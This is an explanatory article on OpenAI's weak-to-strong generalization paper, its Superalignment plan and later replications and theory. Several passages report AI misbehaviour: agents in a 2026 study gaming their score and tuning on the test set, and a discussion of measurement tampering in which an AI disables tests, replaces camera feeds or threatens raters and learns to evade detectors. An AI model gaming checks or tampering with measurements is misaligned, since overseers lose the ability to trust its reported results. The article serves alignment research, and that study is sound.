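# OpenAI's Weak-to-Strong Generalization Paper and the Superalignment Launch of December 2023

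## The supervision problem and the experiment that stands in for it

On December 14, 2023, OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the first paper from its Superalignment team. "Superalignment" is OpenAI's word for getting AI systems much smarter than humans to do what people intend. The company formed the team in July 2023 under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, who were both among the paper's twelve authors. The paper tests whether a weak AI model can train a much stronger one to outperform it. The weak model stands in for a human, and the strong one for a system beyond human ability. The strong models outperformed their weak teachers in nearly every setting, but fell well short of what they could do with correct training data. With the paper, OpenAI also released code and opened a $10 million grants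 programme (OpenAI, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, 2023).

### Where human ratings run out

The team was worried about the method that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model only to continue text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model towards behaviour that human raters rate highly. Raters read a conversation and two or more candidate replies, then mark the reply they prefer. Engineers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two replies a rater would prefer. The reward model gives each reply a score, and a standard function converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater would pick one reply over the other. Finally, the assistant produces replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts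 the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Human judgement enters the method only through the comparisons, so the quality of everything that follows depends on how good they are. Leike had worked on this method for four years at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in early 2021, as Daniel Filan recounted in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

Collin Burns, the paper's lead author, previewed the work a few days before its release in a talk also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. One of its examples was a short piece of code that takes a 2, doubles it and outputs 4. A rater can see whether the assistant that wrote it misunderstood the task, which is all RLHF requires. In the paper, Burns and colleagues consider a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No rater could tell whether the code does what the user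 wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

RLHF can still run at this point, since raters can choose the reply they prefer and a reward model can be trained on their choices. But nobody knows how a model trained on human judgements about simpler code will behave on code that humans can't judge. Burns and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their results showed naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" without additional work. In the version that appeared at a machine-learning conference the next year, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) changed "will likely" to "may". The weaker wording suits the evidence, which comes from an experiment that only stands in for humans supervising superhuman models.

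### The plan the experiment was meant to serve

The team did not intend to align a superintelligence by hand. In the July launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever gave the goal as "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that would take over the research itself. Burns and colleagues adopt their plan in an appendix and lay it out in four steps:

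1. Once a model is capable enough to automate machine-learning research, and alignment research in particular, the goal is to align that model well enough to do the work safely and productively.
2. Researchers align it with the most scalable techniques they have. The candidates include RLHF, adversarial training, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong methods.
3. They validate the result, by red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) and by interpretability (studying the model's internal workings).
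4. They give the validated model a large amount of compute and have it research how to align vastly smarter systems, then repeat the process from there.

Weak-to-strong methods belong to the second step. Burns and colleagues argue that RLHF alone would probably not be enough there, because the first model able to automate the research will likely already be superhuman in some important respects. Its human supervisors would then be weak supervisors from the start.

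Such methods would therefore have to cover a much shorter distance than the distance to superintelligence. In a companion essay, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike roughly estimated both distances in effective pretraining compute. The target was a model less than four orders of magnitude above human level, whereas superintelligence might be more than ten orders above. He thought the four might be within reach, with perhaps one coming from plain weak-to-strong training, one or two from the fact that judging work is easier than producing it, and the rest from other techniques. He called the figure an educated guess with sizeable error bars, and compute is a poor proxy for ability. The real distance could be longer, because a model that matches human researchers at every relevant task will be far ahead of them at some.

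Burns and colleagues suggest that supervisors would try to get judgements from such a model about whether an action endangers people, a statement is true, or a piece of code has a backdoor. If the judgements proved robust enough, researchers could build a reward model from them and use it to train other systems. Otherwise, they could ask the model individual questions and use the answers to look for a better solution.

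The plan rests on assumptions that Burns and colleagues list but do not vouch for. One is that a pretrained model, however intelligent, will have no long-term goals of its own and so no reason to deceive its trainers. Another is that progress will be gradual enough to leave time for using moderately superhuman models before far stronger ones arrive. Leike conceded that the automated researcher might fail, since aligning superintelligence might be too difficult or even impossible. But he argued that it should do at least as well as any human effort, because it is easier to scale up and is assumed to outperform humans at the relevant tasks. That argument holds only if the researcher is already trustworthy, which the second step is meant to ensure.

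### The analogy

In 2023 nobody could test a method for that step directly, because superhuman models did not exist and nobody would have known how to measure whether one was aligned. Most earlier research either studied the future problem through theory or toy examples, or ran experiments in which humans supervised models they could still judge. Burns and colleagues wanted an experiment in which the supervisor was less capable than the model it supervised, as humans would be with superhuman models, so they replaced the human supervisor with a small model.

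It is not obvious that this should work, because the strong model trains on the weak model's answers, mistakes included, and is rewarded for matching them. The research group EleutherAI has pointed out that the effect depends on the student not being too good at its training objective, since a student that matched the labels perfectly would reproduce every error in them. When Burns asked the audience at the talk what to expect, the one answer repeated back was "It gets worse?"

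Pretraining gives some reason to hope that weak supervision can work, because a large model has already learned a great deal about language, code and the world before anyone gives it a task. If it can write complicated code, it presumably has some internal grasp of whether a program does what the user asked for. The supervisor would then only have to show the student which of its existing abilities to use, and labels that are right more often than wrong might be enough for that. Burns and colleagues call this eliciting what the model knows, and they call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student outperforms its supervisor.

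The same may not hold with humans as the supervisors. Burns and colleagues say their setup may be too easy because future models may copy human errors more readily than these students copied small models' errors, and because these students had probably seen human-level answers to similar tasks in pretraining.

Elicitation of this kind differs from scalable oversight, the other main approach to the same problem, which tries to improve the supervision. A second AI system might criticise an answer so that the rater notices its flaws, or break a large task into pieces small enough for a person to check. This works where the task has a helpful structure, for instance where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Weak-to-strong methods accept the flawed labels and try to influence what the student model learns from them.

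The two approaches can be combined. Leike suggested, for example, collecting preferences from humans who have AI assistance and then using weak-to-strong training to build a reward model from them. But Leike was uneasy about relying on generalization alone. On a task that nobody can check, trusting the student is a "leap of faith", and a superhuman model would probably understand when its supervisors were taking one. That would be "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". Leike preferred to use weak-to-strong training as a check on models trained by other means, a more modest role than the paper's abstract might suggest.

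### Three training runs

For each task, Burns and colleagues finetune models three times. (Finetuning is a further, shorter round of training that fits a pretrained model to a particular job.)

The researchers first finetune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. Its predictions on examples outside its training data become the weak labels. They then finetune a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. Finally, they finetune a fresh copy of the same large pretrained model on correct labels. This copy's score is the strong ceiling, a working estimate of what the large model can do when its training labels are correct.

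The supervisor has to label examples it was not trained on. It has already seen the answers to its training examples, so its labels on them would be more accurate than its real ability warrants. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues therefore split each dataset in half. The supervisor trains on the first half and labels the second, and the student trains on the second half with those labels. Examples that share a question or a passage always go into the same half, so that answers don't leak between the two. For chess, they used 50,000 puzzles to train the weak models, another 50,000 to train the students, and 5,000 more for testing.

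On the language tasks, the labels are "soft", meaning that they give the supervisor's probabilities (such as 70% yes) instead of only its final answer. The student can then learn where the supervisor was uncertain.

All the language models came from one series with GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and they spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Burns and colleagues use "GPT-2-level" for a small model in this series, not the GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019. For the reward-modelling task, they measured how accurately a student predicted human preferences but did not train an assistant against the resulting reward model, so the experiment covers only one stage of RLHF. In the companion essay, Leike raised the open question of how well such a reward model would hold up once another system was optimizing hard against it.

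The third run would be impossible in the situation the experiment imitates. If humans cannot judge a task, nobody has the correct labels needed to compute a ceiling or even a test score. A member of Burns's audience raised this problem, asking how anyone would know that a model had generalized in the way its human labellers intended. Burns called it a really important question without an obvious answer, and suggested that researchers might measure how many different generalizations fit the same labels. If several fit and they disagree, researchers should not trust the model. Having correct labels in the experiment creates a smaller risk, because researchers could tune a method until it happens to score well. Burns and colleagues checked against correct labels many times while developing their methods, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

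### Performance gap recovered

The three runs give three scores, and Burns and colleagues combine them into one measure, performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100%. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

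A small experiment with images shows how the measure behaves. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the task was to name the object in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The students were a ResNet-50 and a larger ViT-B/8, which other researchers had pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. Neither network had seen a correct answer to this or any other classification task, so the experiment partly addresses the worry about what the language models had seen in pretraining. Burns and colleagues left both networks unchanged and trained only a simple linear classifier on top of each, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images. They tested on another 10,000.

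| Student | AlexNet (weak supervisor) | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | about 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The ResNet-50 student gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 58%. The ViT-B/8 student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a lower PGR of 41.5%. But the ViT-B/8 student was more accurate, and it even beat the ResNet-50 trained on correct labels, so it would be the better choice for classifying photographs.

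PGR instead measures how much of a given student's ability the weak labels brought out. The labels left 10.7 points unused for the ViT-B/8 and 3 for the ResNet-50. Unused ability concerns the Superalignment team because a superhuman model that performed only slightly above its human teachers would be of little help with alignment research. But PGR can fall while accuracy rises if the ceiling rises faster, so PGR figures for different students do not rank them by quality. The measure is also sensitive to noise when supervisor and ceiling are close together. With a gap of two points, half a point of noise in the student's score shifts PGR by 25 percentage points. And because PGR is calculated from average scores, it does not show which mistakes remain.

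A single score is convenient because a machine can optimize it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, describes a small-scale attempt at something like the plan's fourth step, made at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The researchers set nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to invent better weak-to-strong methods, with PGR as the score. On a set of chat preferences, two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. However, this problem had an answer key, which most alignment problems lack. The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics questions, for example, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a question was often correct, which let them predict the labels without using the weak supervisor.

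## What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested the students on three kinds of task, and how far the students outperformed their supervisors depended heavily on the kind of task. All the models were base models, which had been pretrained but not trained as assistants. The supervisors were trained with about a ten-millionth to a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and the largest student was GPT-4 itself.

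For the language tasks, the researchers converted 22 public datasets, on subjects such as science, reading comprehension, common sense, ethics and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. They split each multiple-choice question into several items, each with one candidate answer to label as right or wrong. They balanced the yes and no answers so that random guessing would score 50%.

The chess puzzles came from the website Lichess. The model received the moves of a game as text and had to generate the best next move rather than choose from a short list. The pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, so the students had some chess ability before they were trained on any labels.

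The third task was reward modelling, using the comparisons OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. This task is the closest of the three to how companies align models, so a poor result here matters more than a poor result at chess.

### Plain training on weak labels

In naive finetuning, the student trains on the weak labels with the ordinary loss and no additional techniques. The table gives the PGR for each task.

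| Task | Supervisor far smaller than student | Best naive results | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (median of 22 datasets) | above 20% | often above 50%, for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors | above 40%, when the two are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | usually about 10% | almost never above 20% | little improvement |

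The language results are encouraging because PGR rose as students grew, and the models that worry the Superalignment team will be larger still. In chess, PGR fell as students grew. With the smallest supervisors, a much larger student was hardly more accurate than a small one. After training on the weak labels, some large students even solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without finetuning. PGR does not reveal this damage because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the same model before finetuning.

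In reward modelling, performance gap recovered (PGR) stayed low even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student, so the difference in model size cannot fully explain the poor results. Burns and colleagues did not know why the results were so much worse than on the language tasks, and listed this as an open question.

### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

One limit on the students' performance was a form of overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples, usually over several passes through the data, and does worse on new ones. These students could overfit without seeing any example twice, because they learned the kinds of mistakes their supervisor made and repeated them on new examples. With unlimited data, naive finetuning should lead a student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

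In the reward-modelling runs, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose at first and then fell, well before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data). The students also agreed with their supervisors on more test examples than the supervisors got right, which is only possible if they shared some of the supervisors' errors. Larger students shared fewer of these errors than smaller ones, even though larger models have more capacity to copy.

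Stopping training at the peak raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 points on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. But the researchers used the correct labels to find the peak, which they called "cheating" because humans supervising a superhuman model would not have those labels. The legitimate alternative is to decide when to stop by checking how well the student matches weak labels it has not trained on. This is a poor guide, because a student can match them better by learning the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by only 5 points instead of 15.

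### Smaller steps and a better-prepared student

Naive finetuning on chess worked when the student and supervisor were close in size, so the researchers tried crossing a wide gap in smaller steps. In this method, called bootstrapping, the smallest model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labels new puzzles for the next. They used two intermediate models before the final student, with 50,000 puzzles at each step. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off under naive finetuning.

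Bootstrapping helped only a little in preliminary tests on language tasks, and not at all in reward modelling. This fits the naive results, where a narrower gap had not brought a higher PGR on those tasks, so splitting up a wide gap could gain little. The result is awkward for the wider alignment plan, which relies on each generation of models helping to align the next.

For reward modelling, a different method, generative finetuning, helped. Before the student saw any weak labels, the researchers trained it to continue the conversations in the ChatGPT data, using all the replies regardless of which ones raters had preferred. This was meant to make the subject matter more prominent in the model's internal representations, so that the student could learn more from the weak labels. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when measured against a strong ceiling that had received the same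 extra training.

Most of the gap remained, however, and PGR reached 30–40% only with the early stopping that relies on correct labels. Some of the replies may have come from humans or stronger models, so the extra text could have shown the student better answers than its supervisor could produce. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this and left a cleaner test, using replies only from weaker models, for later work.

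### The confidence loss

The largest improvement came on the language tasks, from a change to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Naive finetuning penalizes the student for any departure from the weak label. The confidence loss adds a second term that penalizes it for departing from its own current answer:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and w is the weak label, which is the supervisor's probability. The value h is the student's prediction turned into a firm answer, 1 if f is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target, and α sets the weight of the second term. The formula is equivalent to ordinary training towards a blended target:

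target = (1 − α) × w + α × h

Suppose the supervisor gives a 0.3 probability of yes and the student gives 0.8, with a threshold of 0.5 and α at 0.75. The student's prediction is above the threshold, so h is 1, and the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Naive finetuning would pull the student from 0.8 towards 0.3. With the confidence loss, training raises the student's prediction slightly, so it still disagrees with the supervisor.

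The same arithmetic can reinforce a mistake. If the right answer is yes, the supervisor gives 0.9 and the student gives 0.4, then h is 0 and the target is 0.225. Training then pushes the student further from the truth, even though the supervisor's label is correct. The method therefore depends on the student being right more often than the supervisor when they disagree.

Two design details make that more likely to work. The weight α rises from zero to its full value (0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others) over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels guide the student before its own answers count for much. The threshold also moves so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as yes. This keeps the student from giving the same answer to everything, but it assumes that the researchers know roughly how common each answer is. It is also practical only when there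 are few possible answers, which rules out open-ended writing.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied the supervisor's errors less often. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive finetuning. It could also hurt performance on datasets where larger models score lower even with correct labels.

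Many other standard methods brought no reliable gain in preliminary tests. The researchers tried stronger regularization (techniques that limit how closely a model fits its data), averaging the model's weights over training, and rewarding consistent answers to rephrased questions. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but no longer helped at 70–80%. The researchers did not fully tune these methods, so some might work with more effort.

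The headline claim in OpenAI's announcement, based on the confidence-loss result, was that a GPT-2-level model could elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities", with "close to GPT-3.5-level performance". Further down the page, Burns and colleagues placed the result "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5" and added that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". The claim is fair for the language tasks, where the typical student scored in that range, but answering yes-or-no questions on 22 benchmarks is a small part of what GPT-4 can do. In reward modelling, the student in the paper's main example was already a GPT-3.5-level model, and it fell well short of its own ceiling.

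The confidence loss's contribution to the language result is also less clear than it looks. In the introduction to Burns and colleagues' paper, naive finetuning of GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor recovers about half the gap, but the results section gives about 25% for the smallest supervisor. Both passages give nearly 80% with the confidence loss, so the improvement is between 30 and 55 percentage points, depending on the starting figure.

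### A replication with open models

Outsiders could not repeat these experiments exactly, because the GPT-4 family and the ChatGPT comparison data are private. EleutherAI ran a smaller version with public models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise the much larger Llama 3 8B. It started with 25 language datasets and excluded four on which every model was already nearly perfect. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 that remained, which shows that the basic effect is not limited to OpenAI's models.

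The added methods did much less well. The confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was small enough to be chance (p = 0.135). EleutherAI estimated that its two models fell in a part of OpenAI's graph where the confidence loss had little effect, so this result does not contradict OpenAI's. Testing the large gain OpenAI reported would require a much larger student.

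EleutherAI also used the trained student to relabel its training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and then repeated both steps. It tried two other loss functions, and it used simple classifiers on Llama's internal activations to find and remove suspicious labels or to replace the labels altogether. None of these methods helped consistently, and the classifiers often made the results worse.

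The team suggested that plain training might already bring out nearly everything the student knew about these tasks. If so, part of the remaining gap to the strong ceiling would be ability that the large model had learned from the correct labels, which no method for eliciting existing knowledge could recover. Performance gap recovered (PGR) cannot separate this newly learned ability from knowledge that the weak labels failed to bring out.

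### Why a student can outperform its teacher

One of OpenAI's experiments suggests that finetuning a large model on weak labels makes correct answers easier to find in its internal activations, as well as teaching it the supervisor's answers. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to read the correct answer from the large model's final activations, and it was right 72% of the time. When they first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained the classifier on correct ones, accuracy rose to 78%, compared with 82% for finetuning the whole model on correct labels. The weakly finetuned model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the classifier's, so its activations contained information that its answers did not reflect.

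Theorists have since worked out conditions under which a student must improve on its teacher. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) consider a crude teacher that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse holds, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly and learn nothing else. A student with a good representation of meaning will tend to treat a review and its paraphrases alike. If it copies the teacher's mistake on one review, it will also get the paraphrases wrong, and the teacher may have labelled many of those correctly. Copying the mistake therefore makes the student fit its training labels worse overall.

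The same reasoning explains how the student can handle reviews the teacher left unlabelled, since many resemble correctly labelled ones. The proof assumes that the teacher is right more often than wrong within each class, that mislabelled and unlabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer.

When Lang and colleagues tried this on real film reviews, the teacher mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, while the student mislabelled only 4% in the worst of five runs. The student did not correct the teacher's errors on positive reviews, where the teacher's error rate was 33% and the student's worst was 35%. The theory predicted this difference because the mislabelled positive reviews had weaker connections to correctly labelled ones. On the reviews without labels, the student's worst error rates were 16% for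 negative and 29% for positive, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

A second account predicts the size of the gain from how far the student departs from its teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this departure the misfit and prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where all three are average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

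The proof represents the functions the student can learn as a region that contains the true function but not the teacher's. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest to the teacher. If the region is convex, meaning that a blend of any two functions in it is also in it, that point must be closer to the true function than the teacher is. The inequality then follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

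Charikar and colleagues assume that the task is to predict a number, that the student can represent the truth, and that training finds the best fit to the teacher over the whole data distribution. They also show that the result still holds, with extra error terms, when the student can only approximate the truth and sees a limited sample. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification, the kind of task in most of OpenAI's experiments.

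But disagreement alone does not show improvement. A student that cannot represent the truth may disagree with its teacher because it is worse. If the student can represent the teacher's function exactly, including its errors, the misfit falls to zero and the theorem does not guarantee any gain. OpenAI's researchers expected naive finetuning on unlimited data to produce this perfect imitation.

Both accounts assume that the student has a good representation. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study what pretraining contributes to it. In their simplified model, the right answer depends on a single direction in the data, which the student has to find. They assume that pretraining has already revealed a direction close enough to the right one, and that the teacher's direction is imperfect but better than random. A student that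 starts at random makes no progress on a hard task of this kind, even with correct labels, but one that starts near the right direction can improve on its teacher until the teacher's bias stops it from getting closer.

Other theorists have found that a student can outperform its teacher without pretraining in some settings, such as under strong regularization, so pretraining is not strictly necessary. But Yao and colleagues have evidence that it matters for actual language models, not only in their simplified model. They tested hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of the public Pythia and OLMo models saved at different points in pretraining. Students from early checkpoints failed to outperform their supervisors, and the ability emerged fairly abruptly as pretraining went on.

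## Whether the results carry over to humans and larger models

Pretraining gives a student the knowledge it needs to improve on its teacher, but a model that has read enough human writing also learns what people tend to say and believe, including their mistakes. After training on human labels, it might give its own best judgement, or it might repeat what it predicts its supervisors would say. Burns and colleagues called this problem imitation saliency and thought it might make their results look too good. Their students had no special practice at imitating small language models, and the larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than the smaller ones did. Humans may be much easier for a future model to imitate than small models were for these students.

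### When the student can predict its teacher's mistakes

The researchers tested an extreme version of the problem by adding the weak supervisor's prediction to the student's prompt. They ended every question with "I think this is correct. What do you think?", or the same words with "incorrect", depending on that prediction. The student could then match its training labels by repeating one word from the prompt.

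The improvement over the supervisor almost vanished. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with naive finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but the uncertainty on its average PGR was more than twice the average.

A future model would have to work out what its supervisors believe, which is harder than reading it in the prompt. But a second experiment suggests that imitation can be a problem even when the supervisor's answer is not in the prompt. The researchers took a language model's internal representation of each of several science questions, which is a long list of numbers. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only the first part of the list, and the student was a classifier that used more of it, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The student did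 little better than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right.

The researchers then replaced these labels with correct answers, flipping some of them at random to keep the accuracy the same. The student did much better than these labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. When the researchers instead added random errors to a weak classifier's labels, the student recovered to about that classifier's original accuracy, filtering out the added errors but keeping the classifier's own mistakes.

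The pattern of errors also made a large difference when Burns and colleagues finetuned whole language models. For each dataset, they made several sets of labels with the same number of errors, placed on random questions, on the longest or shortest ones, or on those where the strong ceiling model was least confident or most confidently right. Students quickly learned a rule such as "long questions have the wrong label", whereas with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

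A small model that is right as often as a human may be a poor substitute for one, because the results depend on which questions people get wrong and whether a large model can learn the pattern. Human mistakes are unlikely to be random. If raters consistently prefer confident or flattering answers, for example, the student can learn that preference. Burns and colleagues suggested a more direct check, in which schoolchildren of about eight or nine would supervise the strongest available models to see whether the results looked similar.

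### Abilities the students may have seen in pretraining

Pretraining leakage could also make the results look too good. The student models were pretrained on a large amount of human text, which very probably included science questions like those in the tests. If that text included correct answers to such questions, the weak supervisor's labels may do little more than indicate which kind of question is being asked. Pretraining could not help in this way with a superhuman ability, because the text would contain no human examples of it.

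On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues tested the models without finetuning, using a prompt with five worked examples and then a new question. Small models did badly, but on many tasks the largest models did about as well as they did after finetuning on correct labels, so much of this knowledge was easy to bring out. The chess models also had ability before they were trained on the supervisor's labels, since very weak labels sometimes made them worse.

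The researchers repeated the test with five examples labeled by the weak supervisor. For the largest students, this matched or beat naive finetuning on weak labels, although finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better still. Accuracy was lower than with five correct examples, so the supervisor's mistakes did some harm. The researchers suspected, but had not tested, that leakage helps prompting more than it helps finetuning, because a prompt works best when the task resembles text the model has already seen.

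The image experiment partly addresses the worry about leakage, because its students outperformed AlexNet without having seen any classification labels in pretraining. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that a model did not get by reading human answers. But humans can easily name the object in a photograph, and even a network trained without labels may naturally sort photographs by object. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether a judgement that no human can make would be as easy to elicit.

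### Why not just tell the model what to do?

The framing of the experiment is also open to question. The student is supposed to go beyond its labels, so faithfully adopting them counts as a failure, whereas most discussions of alignment treat faithfully adopting people's stated preferences as a success. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues asked whether the strong model would follow the supervisor's "underlying intent". Intent differs from stated preferences when people misjudge what they are evaluating. For example, someone who approves a program because they missed its security hole does not want the model to learn to write security holes.

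A further objection is that people who cannot understand two options will choose between them almost at random, so a sensible company would stop collecting such labels. It could instead train the model to follow instructions on a wide range of tasks that people can check, and then tell it to do a good job without hurting anyone. Following instructions seems a more natural lesson from that training than following them only until the task becomes too hard for humans.

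Telling the model what to do relies on its ability to judge whether an action faithfully follows a user's instruction, including on tasks where nobody can check. This is one of the judgements that Burns and colleagues wanted to elicit. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike describes a similar hope for honesty, that the model would learn what "truth" means from questions humans can answer and apply it to questions they cannot. Direct instruction therefore avoids the worst labels but still depends on generalization from easy tasks to hard ones.

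The researchers ran some early tests of this kind, using correct labels but only on easy examples. The chess puzzles came from Lichess, which rates them by how well human players do on them. Models trained on easy puzzles beat their untrained versions on the test set as a whole, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than those in their training data. But on puzzles rated above 2000, they did about the same as the untrained models or slightly worse.

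On the language tasks, the researchers counted a question as easy if small models could reliably answer it. Training on easier questions generally gave lower accuracy, although the large models often did well anyway. It is therefore reasonable to hope that training on easy questions will work for large models on familiar kinds of question, but the chess results show that it can fail on the hardest cases, which are the ones that matter here. Even chess puzzles rated above 2000 are hard only by human standards, and people can still check the answers.

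The analogy is loosest for reward modelling. Human supervisors of a superhuman model would know roughly what they want but might not understand its work. A small model that mispredicts a rater's preference may have failed to understand the replies, or it may have misjudged what raters value. The experiment does not separate these failures, and only the first resembles the problem humans would face.

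### A narrower problem

Greenblatt, Roger and Shlegeris argued in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), published nine days after OpenAI's paper, that there may be no method that works for every kind of weak supervision. They thought that using the confidence loss meant hoping that truth stands out more inside the model than the supervisor's opinion does. In a model pretrained on human text, they thought the supervisor's opinion would very likely stand out more. They also saw the OpenAI researchers' failure to find a technique that reliably improved results as some evidence against a general solution.

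They preferred to work on measurement tampering, a narrower problem they had already studied at the research group Redwood Research. Measurement tampering happens when an AI system interferes with the measurements people use to judge its work. It might replace a camera feed, disable a program's tests or threaten the human raters. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) had introduced four text datasets for testing ways to detect it.

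The problem is easier in one respect, because the measurements are good enough to judge the work as long as nobody tampers with them. Researchers do not also have to correct a supervisor's innocent mistakes. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed to two further features that a detection method could use:

- A failed attempt to tamper may leave evidence behind. An AI system that is not trying to tamper may never produce such evidence.
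- Several measurements can agree for different reasons. All the tests on a program might pass because the program works, or because something has disabled them. A model that predicts the test results may represent these two causes differently, and researchers could look for the difference in its internal activations.

They admitted that they had no definition of tampering precise enough to settle whether a dataset had this structure. A reader objected in the comments that penalizing an AI system whenever the detector catches it would teach a clever enough system to avoid detection. The reply was that a detector that reads the model's internals might keep up as the model becomes more capable. That is still a hope, and the reader's objection applies to any detector that researchers train against.

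The same discussion returned to the idea of asking the model directly. One person replied that it was "totally plausible" this would work even for quite powerful models, with training on data that humans understand. But it might fail where people have no idea what is going on, for example with a model that has learned by reinforcement learning to design useful proteins that work for reasons humans might not understand.

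The evidence against a general method was fairly weak in 2023. OpenAI's researchers had tried many techniques only briefly, so their failure to find a reliable method did not show that none existed. A more thorough search came three years later.

### Anthropic's search for better methods

Wen and colleagues had their AI agents work on predicting which of two chat replies people would prefer, the kind of task where the 2023 results had been worst. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined working time, while the human researchers reached 0.23. Some of the test questions came from the same sources as the training data, and the rest came from different ones.

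The agents worked separately but shared their findings and code. Their final score was higher when the researchers gave each one a different direction to start from. Otherwise, they concentrated on a few ideas, such as having the student train on its own predictions.

The comparison with the human result somewhat overstates how well the agents did, because they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, which meant they were tuning their methods on the test set. The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Blocking one tended to lead the agents to another, and Wen and colleagues concluded that future work should test such methods on entirely new datasets.

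They tested two of the agents' methods on checking mathematical answers and computer code, and allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, which was much weaker on code.

The researchers also tried a method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which replies people found more helpful. They chose one that had scored 0.78 in the original search, not the one that had scored 0.97. It works in four steps:

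1. It asks the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the two replies.
2. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example, from signs such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees.
3. It combines the two opinions into a new label. Where the teacher seems unreliable, the label moves towards the student's own view.
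4. It trains the student on the new labels, then uses the trained student to improve the labels again, and repeats this once more.

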